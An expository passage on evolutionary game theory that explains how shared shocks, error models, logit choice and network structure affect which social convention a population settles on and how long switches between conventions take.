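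Fudenberg and Harris (1992), in *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, apply the noise to payoffs instead. A good or bad spell for system A affects all its users alike, and the numbers using each system grow or shrink accordingly. The shocks follow Wiener processes, which are continuous random paths whose successive movements are independent. The random movements in x are now proportional to x(1 − x), so they shrink to zero as the population approaches either convention. If almost nobody runs A, for example, a good spell for A benefits almost nobody, and x hardly moves.

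Payoff shocks therefore can't bring back a strategy that has died out. In the two-computer game, if the shocks to A and B are equally large and small enough, the population eventually approaches one convention and never leaves it. Fudenberg and Harris find that the long-run distribution in their model can depend on the starting point unless mutation keeps reintroducing both strategies. As the mutation rate and the variance of the shocks both go to zero, the distribution concentrates on the risk-dominant convention, the one whose strategy is the better choice when the others are equally likely to play either. Here that convention is all A, which independent errors also favour in the dormitory. But the result depends on the underlying error-free dynamics, so the agreement between the two approaches is less reassuring than it looks.

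### What a rare shared shock does to the dormitory

Suppose that in 1 percent of periods a crash wipes every machine in the dormitory, and each student reinstalls whichever system is at hand, A or B with equal probability. In the other 99 percent, students err independently with probability 0.1 as before.

When ten students choose at random, three or fewer end up with A in 176 of 1,024 cases, or about 17 percent. A crash therefore moves the dormitory from all A to all B about one time in six. The probability of leaving all A in any given period becomes

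0.01 × 0.172 + 0.99 × 0.0000091 = 0.00173,

and the expected wait falls from about 110,000 periods to about 580. The crashes account for more than 99 percent of these departures.

The crashes shorten the wait almost entirely because the extra errors happen at the same time. The crashes raise the average error rate only from 10 to 10.4 percent, and if students erred independently at 10.4 percent, the wait would still be about 84,000 periods. Yet the correlation between any two students' errors is only about 0.017, which a researcher comparing students in pairs could easily miss.

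The wait to leave all B also falls, but only from 78 periods to 48, because independent errors already upset that convention fairly often. Shared shocks raise the share of time the dormitory spends at all B from 0.07 percent to 7.6 percent.

Because of the crashes, more careful students would not delay the switch much. If the ordinary error rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, independent errors alone would take some 860 billion periods to move the population out of all A, but with the crashes the wait would still be about 580 periods. Where shared shocks exist, a calculation based on independent errors can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the discrepancy grows as the individual error rate falls.

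The size of this effect depends on what the shock makes people do. If a crash makes everyone choose by coin toss, A's share falls to around one half, which is still on A's side of the threshold. Among ten people, chance often makes the split uneven enough to cross the threshold, but among 100 it rarely does. In a dormitory of 100, the chance that 33 or fewer students end up with A is about 0.04 percent, and the wait to leave all A would be more than 200,000 periods. A shock that pushed everybody towards B, such as a fault that disabled system A for a while, would move a population of any size to B.

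Ecologists make the same distinction when they study extinction. Some chance events affect individuals separately, such as whether an animal finds food, while others, such as a harsh winter, affect them all. *Dominance to egalitarian transition in diverse communities* (2024) explains that separate events produce fluctuations proportional to the square root of the population size, whereas shared conditions produce fluctuations proportional to the size itself. Relative to population size, quadrupling the population therefore halves the fluctuations from separate events and leaves those from shared conditions unchanged. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, report that the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with population size if only individual luck matters, but that environmental variation can reduce this to a power law, which rises far more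 slowly. *Population dynamics under demographic and environmental stochasticity* (2022) proves a result of this kind for a single species subject to both. A convention can come back, unlike an extinct species, but both problems involve the wait for a large, improbable fluctuation.

Shared shocks need not cause switches if their size is limited. Albrecht and colleagues study a population in which a random mixture of types replaces a small fixed fraction of the members each generation. They prove that if the fraction is small enough, a population that has come close enough to one convention stays near it forever. When one of their examples is given exactly the payoffs of the two computer systems, a population on B can never leave it if the disturbance replaces less than about 10 percent of the members per generation. For a population on A, the threshold is about 27 percent. Even the worst possible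 disturbance in every generation would not dislodge the population, because adjustment undoes part of each disturbance before the next arrives. The Wiener processes in the continuous models have no such limit, and neither do independent errors among ten students, since all ten can err at once.

A crash is an outside event, so a switch that it sets off is not spontaneous, but the jump can look exactly like a spontaneous one. The periods without a switch are more useful for telling the two apart. With independent errors at 10 percent, five or more of the ten students err in the same period about once in 600 periods. With the crashes, this happens about once in 130, and in a dormitory on A most of those episodes end with everyone back on A.

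## Which convention errors favour in the long run

In the dormitory of ten students, it takes seven simultaneous errors to upset all A but only four to upset all B, so the students spend nearly all their time on A. If the error rate is a small number ε, the chance of leaving all B in a given period is about 210ε⁴, and the chance of leaving all A is about 120ε⁷. The students therefore spend about 0.57ε³ times as long on B as on A, and this ratio approaches zero as errors become rarer. Only all A is stochastically stable, meaning that its share of the time does not shrink to zero as the error rate does, even though all B is also a strict equilibrium.

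Foster and Young introduced this test in 1990. If agents adjust without errors, theory predicts only that the population will settle on one of the conventions. With rare errors, the population usually spends almost all of its time in one particular convention, wherever it began. Blume proves that the share of time spent in each state approaches a limit as noise shrinks, provided that choice probabilities vary continuously with the noise. In that limit, the population spends all its time in states where it could have ended up without errors.

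### Counting errors in adaptive play

The resistance of a transition is the smallest number of errors that can cause it. In the dormitory, this is four or seven, depending on the direction of the transition. As ε shrinks, these exponents determine the long-run outcome, and the factors 210 and 120 stop mattering. Best responses add nothing to the resistance because their probability does not shrink with ε.

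Young worked out the method for a model called adaptive play. The game has two roles, and a randomly chosen person fills each role in each round. Apart from occasional mistakes, each player chooses the best response to a random sample of recent choices by people in the other role. The state of the process is a record of a limited number of recent rounds, and a convention is a record in which everyone made the same choice.

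Suppose the players choose between the two computer systems, the record covers ten rounds, and each sample contains five choices. A player then picks A if the sample contains at least two A's. If the record contains only B's, players in the second role may choose A by mistake in two successive rounds. Players in the first role who sample both mistakes will choose A, correctly given what they saw. Once two of them have done so, players in the second role can sample those choices and pick A as well. If enough later samples also contain at least two A's, A fills the record without another error. The resistance from B to A is therefore two. Players choose B only if their sample contains at least four B's, so the resistance from A to B is four.

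This route requires improbable samples, but their probability doesn't depend on ε, so the chance of leaving all B is proportional to ε² and the chance of leaving all A is proportional to ε⁴. If errors become ten times rarer, B's share of the time falls about a hundredfold. The two mistakes needed to leave all B don't have to happen at the same time, because both stay on record for a while. But the record has to be comfortably longer than the sample, or the mistakes would drop out before others could respond to them.

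### Trees

With more than two conventions, a population can leave each one in several directions, so comparing single transitions is no longer enough. Young's method is to pick one convention as the root and draw one arrow out of each of the others, so that following the arrows from any convention leads to the root. This forms a tree, whose total resistance is the sum of the resistances along its arrows. The convention at the root of the tree with the lowest total resistance is stochastically stable. If several conventions tie, the method alone doesn't determine what share of the time the population spends in each.

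An exact formula for Markov chains explains why. The long-run share of each state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. With only two conventions, each has a single tree with a single arrow, and the formula reduces to the p / (p + q) of the dormitory example. When ε is small, each product is of order ε raised to the cost of the tree, so the tree with the lowest cost outweighs all the others. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, traces the mathematics to Freidlin and Wentzell's work on physical systems under small random disturbances.

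### Why the better-paid convention can lose

In the computer systems example, A has a higher payoff and is also easier to reach. Bergin and Lipman use a game in which these advantages belong to different strategies.

| Payoff to the player | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each agent earns 8 when everyone plays strategy 1 and 6 when everyone plays strategy 2. But strategy 2 becomes the best response once more than 40 percent of the population plays it, while strategy 1 needs more than 60 percent. Among 100 agents, it therefore takes about 40 errors to move the population from all 1 to all 2, and about 60 to move it back. Because all 2 is harder to leave, it is stochastically stable, and the population spends nearly all its time there despite the lower payoff.

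The same reasoning applies to every game with two strategies and random matching. If A is the best response when more than a share x* of agents use it, then moving the population away from everyone playing B takes errors by a share x* of agents, and moving it away from everyone playing A takes errors by a share 1 − x*. The all-A convention is therefore harder to leave exactly when x* is below one half, which is also the condition for A to be risk-dominant. In the table, strategy 2 is risk-dominant because its average payoff against an even split is 5, compared with 4 for strategy 1.

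The amount players earn at a convention does not by itself affect whether errors favour it in the long run. Suppose each player receives an extra 10 whenever their partner plays strategy 1. Each player now earns 18 when everyone plays 1 and still earns 6 when everyone plays 2, but the prediction doesn't change, because players get the bonus whichever strategy they choose. Agents respond only to the difference their own choice makes, and an agent who tries strategy 1 when everyone else plays 2 still earns 0 instead of 6.

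Blume calculates how rare errors must be for the prediction to apply in a population of 100 where the risk-dominant strategy has a threshold of 40 percent. Agents who err in this example choose the rival strategy more often than the risk-dominant one. When agents choose at random 17 percent of the time, this bias cancels the advantage of risk dominance, and the two conventions are about equally likely. At 10 percent, the most likely state near the risk-dominant convention is 20,000 times as likely as the one near its rival. As errors become rarer still, the bias does not affect which convention prevails.

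### Three strategies

With three strategies, pairwise risk dominance no longer guarantees stochastic stability. *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players* (Miękisz, 2012) notes that Young had already given a game in which one strategy risk-dominates each of the others but is not stochastically stable. The following payoffs have this property.

| Payoff to the player | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
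|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Player plays 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Agents get the highest payoff when everyone plays strategy 3. Strategy 3 also does better than each alternative when the other agents are split evenly between it and that alternative. For instance, if half of them play strategy 2 and half play strategy 3, strategy 3 yields 6.5 and strategy 2 yields 6.

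For a population to move from everyone playing strategy 2 to everyone playing strategy 3, 40 percent of agents must play 3 by mistake. The reverse move takes 60 percent if the mistaken agents choose 2, but only 37.5 percent if they choose 1, because strategy 3 earns nothing against strategy 1, while strategy 2 earns 5. When 37.5 percent play 1 and the rest play 3, strategies 2 and 3 both earn 5 on average and strategy 1 earns 2.25. One more error then makes 2 the best response for everyone, including the agents who chose 1 by mistake.

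Moving the population from all 1 to all 2 requires errors by 12.5 percent of agents. The tree for strategy 2 that requires the fewest errors has arrows from 1 and from 3, for a total of 12.5 + 37.5 = 50 percent of the population. For strategy 3, the tree with the fewest errors runs from 1 to 2 to 3 and requires 12.5 + 40 = 52.5 percent. Trees rooted at 1 require far more, since leaving all 2 for 1 takes 87.5 percent. Strategy 2 is therefore stochastically stable by a narrow margin, which depends on errors in favour of strategy 1, even though the population hardly ever settles on 1.

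A strategy meets the stricter condition of global risk dominance if it is a best response whenever half the other agents play it, whatever the other half plays. Strategy 3 does not meet this condition, because when half the others play 3 and half play 1, strategy 2 yields 5 and strategy 3 yields 4. According to Miękisz, researchers have proved that globally risk-dominant strategies are stochastically stable both in adaptive play and on a square lattice where agents play against their nearest neighbours.

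### Logit choice and the potential

Under logit choice, potential games have an exact formula for the stationary distribution at every noise level. In these games, a single function of all agents' choices, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes strategy. All symmetric games with two strategies are potential games. For the two computer systems, the potential is a sum over all pairs of partners, in which a pair on A counts 2, a pair on B counts 1 and a mixed pair counts 0. In general, a pair on A counts a − c and a pair on B counts d − b.

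Compare two configurations, meaning complete lists of who plays what, that differ only in one agent's choice. When that agent gets a turn, the chance of choosing the second configuration over the first is in the ratio exp(β × the difference in payoff), which equals exp(β × the difference in potential). Now suppose that the long-run probabilities of the two configurations stand in the same ratio. Moves from the first to the second are then exactly as frequent as moves back, so these probabilities do not change over time. The same holds for every such pair of configurations. The long-run probability of a configuration is therefore

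P(configuration) = exp(β × potential) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β × potential) over all configurations. The approach goes back to *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), in which Blume studied agents on a lattice.

Four users in a ring, each working with two neighbours and adding up the payoffs, show how it works.

| Configuration | Number of arrangements | Potential | Share of time, β = 1 | Share of time, β = 2 |
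|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 1 | 8 | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| One user on B | 4 | 4 | 6.5% | 0.13% |
| Two neighbours on B | 4 | 3 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| Two opposite users on B | 2 | 0 | 0.06% | under 0.001% |
| One user on A | 4 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| All B | 1 | 4 | 1.6% | 0.03% |

As β grows, the share of time the population spends in the configuration with the highest potential approaches one. That configuration is the risk-dominant convention, because it has the larger of a − c and d − b on every link. Blume points out that this holds for any network shape. In the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, the two differences are 4 and 6, so strategy 2 has the higher potential even though coordinating on strategy 1 gives the higher payoff. The population nearly maximises the total incentive to conform, which can differ from total payoff.

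The number of arrangements matters too. At β = 1, the ring is four times as likely to have one B user as to have four, although these configurations have the same potential, because there are four ways to have one. In a large population these numbers become enormous, and Miękisz shows that they can overturn the prediction of stochastic stability. With a low but fixed noise level and enough agents, every configuration is extremely improbable, and the population spends its time near the convention with the best combination of high potential and many deviations that lower the potential only slightly. In some of his three-strategy games on a lattice, agents hardly ever play the stochastically stable strategy, although it is globally risk-dominant and gives everyone the highest payoff. Stochastic stability fixes the population size and then lets the noise vanish. For a large society with ordinary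 error rates, letting the population grow first may be the better approximation.

### The same process in a magnet

Physicists know logit choice in potential games as Glauber dynamics. In the Ising model of a magnet, every atom on a grid points up or down, and two neighbours have lower energy if they point the same way. Glauber dynamics describes how heat disturbs this order. At each step, a randomly chosen atom takes each direction with a probability proportional to exp(−energy / temperature). Logit choice is the same process, with agents in place of atoms, strategies in place of directions, minus the potential in place of energy, and the noise level 1/β in place of temperature. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) and *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) both treat the two as the same Markov chain for potential games. The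 second adds that this equivalence generally fails for games without a potential, such as matching pennies.

On a square grid, a computer user with n of four neighbours on system A gains 3n − 4 from choosing A over B, which equals 3(n − 2) + 2. The first term is the neighbours' influence, which treats both systems alike and is zero when the neighbours are evenly split. The constant 2 favours A whatever the neighbours do, as an outside magnetic field favours one direction in a magnet. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) describes the Ising model as a coordination game in which neither convention is risk-dominant. A population with two equally good conventions favours neither in the long run, just as a magnet without a field favours neither direction.

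The equivalence holds only if agents revise one at a time. If everyone revises at once, the stationary distribution is quite different, as *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) explains. For example, with β = 3, two users of the computer systems who work only with each other have different systems 0.5 percent of the time if they take turns at random. If they always revise together, this rises to 9.4 percent, because after one of them errs, each is likely to adopt the system the other has just given up. In this example, A still has the largest share of the time.

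A grid can also make the risk-dominant convention spread with almost no errors. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studies agents on a grid who never err and reconsider in random order. If a pair of A users earns 4 instead of 2, the threshold for A is one fifth, so one neighbour in four is enough to make A the best response. Suppose one agent uses A and everyone else uses B. If that agent reconsiders before any of its four neighbours, A disappears. If a neighbour reconsiders first, which happens with probability 4/5, it adopts A. Neither of the two will then switch back, and A spreads from them to the whole grid. In a randomly mixing population of the same size, a fifth of the agents would have to err for A to spread.

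### Bergin and Lipman's objection

Counting errors is a valid way to compare conventions only if errors are about equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman's game shows how much the comparison depends on this assumption. If agents experiment less when they already earn the most they can, errors will be rarer when everyone plays strategy 1. Suppose the error rate is ε where strategy 2 is the best response and ε^α, with α > 1, where strategy 1 is the best response.

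In a population of N, leaving all 1 takes about 0.4N errors and has a probability of order ε^(0.4αN). Leaving all 2 takes about 0.6N errors and has a probability of order ε^(0.6N). All 1 is therefore harder to leave if 0.4α exceeds 0.6, or α > 3/2. The prediction then reverses, and the population spends nearly all its time at all 1, which has the higher payoff.

With α = 3/2, errors are ten times rarer among players of strategy 1 at an error rate of 1 percent, and a hundred times rarer at 0.01 percent. This gap has to keep widening as the error rate approaches zero. Bergin and Lipman acknowledge that if errors are always ten times rarer when everyone plays strategy 1, the limit is the same as with uniform errors.

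This concession is weaker than it looks, because the limiting result may hold only when errors are very rare. With 100 agents, a tenfold difference in error rates multiplies the time spent at all 1 by roughly 10^40, since leaving it takes about 40 errors. Leaving all 2 takes 20 more errors, which multiplies the time at all 1, relative to all 2, by ε^20. The two effects balance at an error rate of about 1 percent. Above that rate, the population spends most of its time at all 1, whatever happens in the limit.

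The reversal is one case of Bergin and Lipman's general result, mentioned earlier, that freely chosen error rates can support any prediction of the model without errors. With two conventions, the time it takes to leave each one depends on the error rates in its own basin of attraction. A modeller who may set these rates separately can therefore divide the population's time between the conventions in any ratio, such as 70 percent at one and 30 percent at the other. Their theorem extends this to any number of conventions and to nearly any way errors might affect the process. They also cite a result of Blume's in which the error rate at a state falls quickly with the number of earlier visits, as it might if people experiment less as they gain experience. More than one long-run outcome is possible here too, because the states that the population visits often early on become harder and harder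 to leave.

### Which kinds of noise preserve the prediction

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, studies which kinds of random error favour the risk-dominant convention. Let d be the payoff advantage of strategy A over strategy B, and let the log-odds of choosing A be βg(d), where g never decreases. Logit choice has g(d) = d, while uniform errors make g a positive constant when d is positive and minus that constant when d is negative. Both satisfy g(−d) = −g(d), so an error that loses a given amount of payoff is equally likely whichever strategy is better. Blume proves that every rule with this symmetry leads a large enough population to the risk-dominant convention as noise vanishes. For every rule without it, the other convention prevails in some coordination game.

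In the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, the advantage of strategy 2 rises steadily from −4 when everyone plays strategy 1 to 6 when everyone plays strategy 2. The long-run odds of everyone playing 2 rather than everyone playing 1 depend on the sum of g over this range. By symmetry, the part from −4 to 0 cancels the part from 0 to 4. The remaining part, from 4 to 6, favours strategy 2.

Bergin and Lipman's error rates break the symmetry, since in their example a mistake that lowers the payoff by 2 is rarer where strategy 1 is the better choice. The disagreement is therefore about why people make errors. People who misjudge a difference in payoff have no reason to do so more often at one convention than at the other, but those who experiment because they are dissatisfied respond to how much they earn, which breaks the symmetry. Misjudgement can also break it. In one of Blume's examples, agents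 see the payoff of the risk-dominant strategy exactly but occasionally misperceive the payoff of the other strategy by a large amount, and the other strategy is favoured in the long run.

Under random matching, where payoffs change in proportion to the number of people playing each strategy, symmetry is always enough. Blume proves that it is also enough for some, but not all, payoffs that change in other ways. It can fail, for example, when people decide whether to join a network whose value grows with the square of its membership. Suppose joining loses 1 if nobody else has joined and gains 2.5 if everybody has, so that the advantage at membership share p is −1 + 3.5p². Joining is better once about 53 percent have joined. Under uniform errors, only the number of errors matters, and staying out prevails because about 53 percent of people must err to upset it, compared with 47 percent to upset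 full membership. Under logit choice, joining prevails because errors near full membership lose people up to 2.5 and are therefore especially rare.

### When costly errors are rarer

Bergin and Lipman also suggest that errors that lose more payoff should vanish faster as noise shrinks. In their game, however, this strengthens the original prediction. The first agent to abandon all 1 loses 4, while the first to abandon all 2 loses 6. Under logit choice, the resistance of a transition is the smallest total payoff that agents must give up through errors to bring it about. In a large population, this is 0.8N for leaving all 1 and 1.8N for leaving all 2, so all 2 is more than twice as hard to leave, compared with one and a half times as hard under uniform errors. The prediction can be reversed only if error rates depend on something besides the payoff lost, such as how satisfied agents are.

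With three or more strategies, the payoff that agents lose by making errors can affect which convention prevails. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, developed a way to calculate this for large populations. They let the noise vanish first and then let the population grow, which replaces the search for the most likely sequence of errors with a search for the most likely continuous path through the possible shares of agents playing each strategy. They solve the problem for a class of three-strategy coordination games under logit choice. If the game has a potential function, the most likely path between two conventions uses only the strategies of those conventions. In other games, the path may begin with errors towards the third strategy and pass through a state in which agents play all three.

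In the earlier three-strategy example, replacing uniform errors with logit choice changes which strategy prevails, even though the payoffs stay the same. Under uniform errors, strategy 2 prevailed because a population on strategy 3 could escape through errors towards strategy 1. Under logit choice, this detour is very unlikely because the first agent to make that error gives up a payoff of 8. The lowest-cost path from 3 to 2 is then direct and has a cost of 0.9N, compared with 0.4N from 2 to 3 and about 0.06N from 1 to 2. The minimum-cost tree has a cost of 0.46N for strategy 3 and 0.96N for strategy 2, so strategy 3 prevails.

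### Populations that mix different rules

Real populations are unlikely to follow a single rule, but Newton shows that a convention is still stochastically stable if all the rules lean towards it. Roughly, a rule leans towards A if a switch from B to A is at least as likely as a switch from A to B in the mirror-image situation, and remains so when more of the others play A. Peski proved in 2010 that everyone playing A is stochastically stable if the process as a whole has this property. Newton proves that the process has it if every agent's rule does. One agent may make uniform errors, another may use logit choice, and a third may alternate between the two. They may revise together or at different times. If A is risk-dominant, all these rules lean towards A, on any network. Some rules for imitating others and for acting in groups also qualify under suitable conditions.

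The theorem doesn't apply if some agents lean towards A and others towards B, as in the earlier example by Mohammadi and colleagues. In that example, two A users get 4 each, two B users get 2 each, and in a mixed pair the A user gets 0 and the B user 3. The risk-seeking 30 percent of the population have a threshold of 2 percent and the risk-averse majority have a threshold of 88 percent, so the two groups can also settle on different strategies. Under uniform errors, the resistances, as percentages of the population, are as follows.

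| Transition | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| From all B to the split | 2% |
| From all A to the split | 12% |
| From the split to all B | 28% |
| From the split to all A | 58% |

The minimum-resistance tree for the split has a total resistance of 14 percent, compared with 40 percent for all B and 60 percent for all A. The split is therefore the only stochastically stable state. The average payoff is 1.97 in the split, 2 in all B and 4 in all A. Differences in the agents' attitudes to risk are enough to produce this outcome, even though all the agents agree that all A would be best and none has an unusual error rate.

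### How much of the result stands

With two strategies, random matching and agents who differ little in their attitude to risk, the prediction that the risk-dominant convention prevails in the long run holds under many versions of the model, including uniform errors, logit choice and mixtures of the two. It requires that the probability of an error depend on the payoff lost in the same way at both conventions, and whether it does is an empirical question. Where experimentation depends on how well people are doing, Bergin and Lipman's objection remains unanswered, and the convention with higher payoffs may prevail.

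The prediction is most secure when the risk-dominant convention is also the better one. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* calls a convention super-dominant if its payoff is at least as high as its rival's and its strategy's worst-case payoff is also at least as high, with one of the two strictly higher. If all agents share the same attitude to risk, a super-dominant convention is stochastically stable for any such attitude, under both uniform errors and logit choice. System A is super-dominant because it gives a higher payoff than B when everyone uses it, and both systems have a worst-case payoff of zero.

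When the higher-paying convention is not the safer one, a modest change in attitudes to risk can change which one prevails. In the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, strategy 2 prevails if agents care only about average payoff and so value an even chance of 8 or 0 at 4. If they all valued that gamble at more than about 5.1, strategy 1 would prevail instead. A forecast that a real population will end up at the safer convention therefore needs evidence about people's errors and attitudes to risk as well as their payoffs. With three or more strategies, it also needs evidence about how quickly errors become rarer as the payoff lost through them rises, because the ranking of conventions can depend on this.

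## How long a switch takes

The risk-dominant convention prevails if a population has enough time, but a common objection is that no real population has that long. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) call the time needed the "ultralong run". They use "long run" for a period only long enough for a population to settle at the convention its starting point leads to.

Larger groups take much longer to switch. Ten students left all B after 78 periods on average. If the dormitory houses 40 students, with the same payoffs and the same error rate of 10 percent, A becomes the better choice once 14 of them run it, so 14 students have to err in the same period. The probability of this is 0.0000185, and the expected wait is about 54,000 periods, or roughly a thousand years if a period is a week. With 100 students, 34 have to err at once, and the wait is about 14 billion periods. Each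 additional ten students multiply the wait by about eight, because the required share of errors hardly changes while the actual share stays closer to 10 percent in a larger group.

Theorists get their sharpest predictions by letting errors become very rare, but rarer errors also make the wait longer. If the 40 students err 1 percent of the time, they take about 5 × 10^17 periods to leave all B. By this reasoning, a convention like the QWERTY keyboard, which has far more users than a dormitory, would last longer than any relevant period.

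These waits depend on strong assumptions: everybody interacts with everybody else, errors have nothing to do with payoffs, and students who don't err respond perfectly. Relaxing any of these can shorten the wait enormously.

### The noise level at which conventions disappear

Suppose that two strategies are equally good, so that a pair on A get 1 each, a pair on B get 1 each and a mixed pair get nothing. In a large, fully mixed population where a share x plays A, the advantage of A is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. An agent who uses logit choice therefore picks A with probability

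f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2x − 1))).

As agents revise their choices, x moves towards f(x) and stops changing when the two are equal. They are always equal at x = 1/2, and whether they are equal anywhere else depends on whether a small lead grows or shrinks. If 60 percent play A and β = 1, revising agents choose A only 55 percent of the time, so the lead shrinks. At β = 3 they choose it 65 percent of the time, so the lead grows until 93 percent play A.

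The slope of f is 2β f(x)(1 − f(x)), which equals β/2 at the midpoint. A small lead grows if this slope is greater than 1, which requires β to be greater than 2. Since f curves upwards below one half and downwards above it, it can equal x at three points at most. When β is greater than 2, there are three such points, and the outer two are the noisy versions of the conventions. When β is 2 or less, the midpoint is the only one. If everyone else agrees, an agent with β = 2 errs with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 percent.

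If the noise is above this critical level, the population has no conventions to switch between. At β = 1, the share of A among 100 agents usually stays between 43 and 57 percent. It keeps crossing the midpoint, but neither side is a convention, because adjustment pulls the population back to the middle.

Below the critical noise level there are two conventions, and the wait for a switch between them grows exponentially with the number of agents. At β = 3, an agent errs 4.7 percent of the time if all the others agree. At this noise level, the wait is about 220 choices per agent with 20 agents, 2,000 with 40, 2 million with 100 and 10^51 with 1,000.

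Repeated switching between two clear conventions is therefore most likely in small groups. A large, well-mixed population can also switch repeatedly, but only if its noise is just below the critical level, where many agents don't follow the prevailing convention. At β = 2.2, a population of 1,000 switches after roughly 45,000 choices per agent, but only 75 percent of agents follow the prevailing convention at any time. If a large, well-mixed population with low noise switched often, shared shocks or changing payoffs would be a better explanation than independent errors.

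### When a better strategy arrives

If one strategy is better than the other, less noise is enough to make the inferior convention disappear. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, study a population that starts on strategy B. Two agents who both play B get 1 each, while two who both play A get 1 + α each. They find a sharp boundary between two regimes. In one, the expected time until most agents play A grows exponentially with the size of the population. In the other, it stays below a fixed limit however large the population is.

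For β above 2, they prove that the switch is fast if α exceeds

(e^(β − 1) + 4 − e) / β − 2.

This condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If the initial error rate (the rate when nobody yet plays A) is 5 percent, the condition requires A's payoff to be about 81 percent higher than B's, while the true boundary is about 74 percent. For the two computer systems, where A's payoff is twice B's, the switch is fast if the initial error rate is above about 4.3 percent. Above about 12 percent, any payoff advantage for A is enough to make the switch fast.

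In the fast regime, Kreindler and Young put the wait at about 20 to 50 choices per agent for an initial error rate of about 5 percent. The computer example at β = 3 is close to the low end of this range. In a very large population, half the users run A after about 16 choices each, and 99 percent do after about 21. A modest drop in the error rate can lengthen the wait from a few weeks to practically forever. At β = 4, where the initial error rate is 1.8 percent, a population of 1,000 would need more than 10^36 choices per user to leave B.

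Just inside the fast regime, the population passes slowly through a bottleneck, because revising agents choose A at a rate only slightly above the share of the population already on A. In the computer example, this happens when around 12 percent of agents are on A. Kreindler and Young prove that the time spent in the bottleneck grows with the inverse square root of the distance between the innovation's advantage, α, and the boundary. If α is a quarter as far above the boundary, the population takes about twice as long to get through.

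In this regime, the average rate of errors is enough to produce a takeover, so errors don't have to coincide as they did in the dormitory. Kreindler and Young point out that lasting differences in taste have the same effect in a large population. If each person has a fixed private liking for A or B, with the right distribution, the shares evolve as they would under logit choice. People with fixed tastes never produce an unusual run of errors, but this kind of takeover doesn't require one. A fast takeover by a better strategy is therefore weak evidence about the kind of noise behind it. The takeover is also one-way, because the old convention is no longer a resting state to which the population could return.

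Limited information can make the takeover even easier. Suppose two agents who both use A get 3 each, two who both use B get 1 each, and each agent responds to a random sample of three agents. One A user in the sample is enough to make A the best response. When 1 percent of the population uses A, about 3 percent of samples include an A user, so the share of A grows quickly from almost nothing. Kreindler and Young prove that whenever one A user in a sample is enough, the switch is fast at any fixed noise level.

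The threshold can disappear when agents test the strategies themselves. In *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez let a revising agent test every strategy once, each against a new random partner, and keep the one with the highest payoff, breaking ties at random. With the two computer systems, an agent who meets an A user while testing A gets 2 and always keeps A. If both tests fail, the agent tosses a coin. The probability of choosing A is x + x(1 − x)/2, which is above x whenever both systems are in use. A then spreads from any starting share, and a little experimentation is enough to introduce it. From 1 percent, it reaches half of a large population after about nine choices per agent.

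These agents do so well because they judge A by its best result and ignore how rarely they could get it. A best-responding agent in a population where 1 percent play A would expect 0.02 from A and 0.99 from B, and would stay with B. Izquierdo and colleagues warn that adding noise is no substitute for a better learning rule. High noise leaves only one resting state, but that state may be far from the best convention.

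### Why neighbours speed up a switch

In a fully mixed population, one A user among thousands of B users has almost no effect on anyone, but on a network where people deal only with a few neighbours, the same user can change a neighbour's best response at once. Ellison showed the size of this difference in 1993, using agents arranged in a circle.

Suppose the users of the two computer systems stand in a ring and each works only with the two people next to them. A user does better with A if at least one neighbour runs it, since A then earns at least 2 in total and B earns at most 1. A single user who installs A by mistake can therefore start a cluster that keeps growing, as on Blume's grid. This happens if a neighbour reconsiders before that user goes back to B, which is the case two times in three.

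With an error rate of 1 percent, such clusters cover half of a long ring after roughly ten choices per user. The length of the ring doesn't affect this time, because clusters start in many places at once. A fully mixed dormitory of 100 students with the same error rate would take about 10^41 periods to leave the state in which everyone uses B.

*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) summarizes Ellison's proof, which considers one small stretch of the ring and assumes the worst case, that nobody outside it ever uses A. Even then, there is a time by which everyone in the stretch is very likely to be using A. If agents outside the stretch also use A, this can only happen sooner. The same argument applies to every stretch of the ring, so the limit on the wait holds for the whole population.

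The ring also makes the wait less sensitive to the error rate. Binmore and Samuelson report Ellison's comparison for 100 agents, 33 of whom must err to upset the convention in a fully mixed population. Halving the error rate makes the switch take about twice as long on the ring, but 2^33 (more than 8 billion) times as long in the mixed population.

All this holds only for moves towards the risk-dominant convention. When everyone on the ring runs A, a user who installs B has two A neighbours, and neither gains by switching to B. A cluster of B users shrinks from its ends, because the users there each have one A neighbour and so prefer A. If the two systems were equally good, a user with one neighbour on each would be indifferent, and the boundaries between clusters would wander. A long ring would then be a changing patchwork of both systems. Local interaction can therefore spread a better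 or safer convention quickly through a large population, but it doesn't make large populations switch back and forth.

### Why well-connected networks are slower

In *The spread of innovations in social networks*, Montanari and Saberi (2010) study logit choice on networks and calculate how the time to reach the risk-dominant convention depends on the network's shape. They find that conventions spread more slowly when people have many contacts, particularly distant ones, whereas a disease spreads faster under those conditions.

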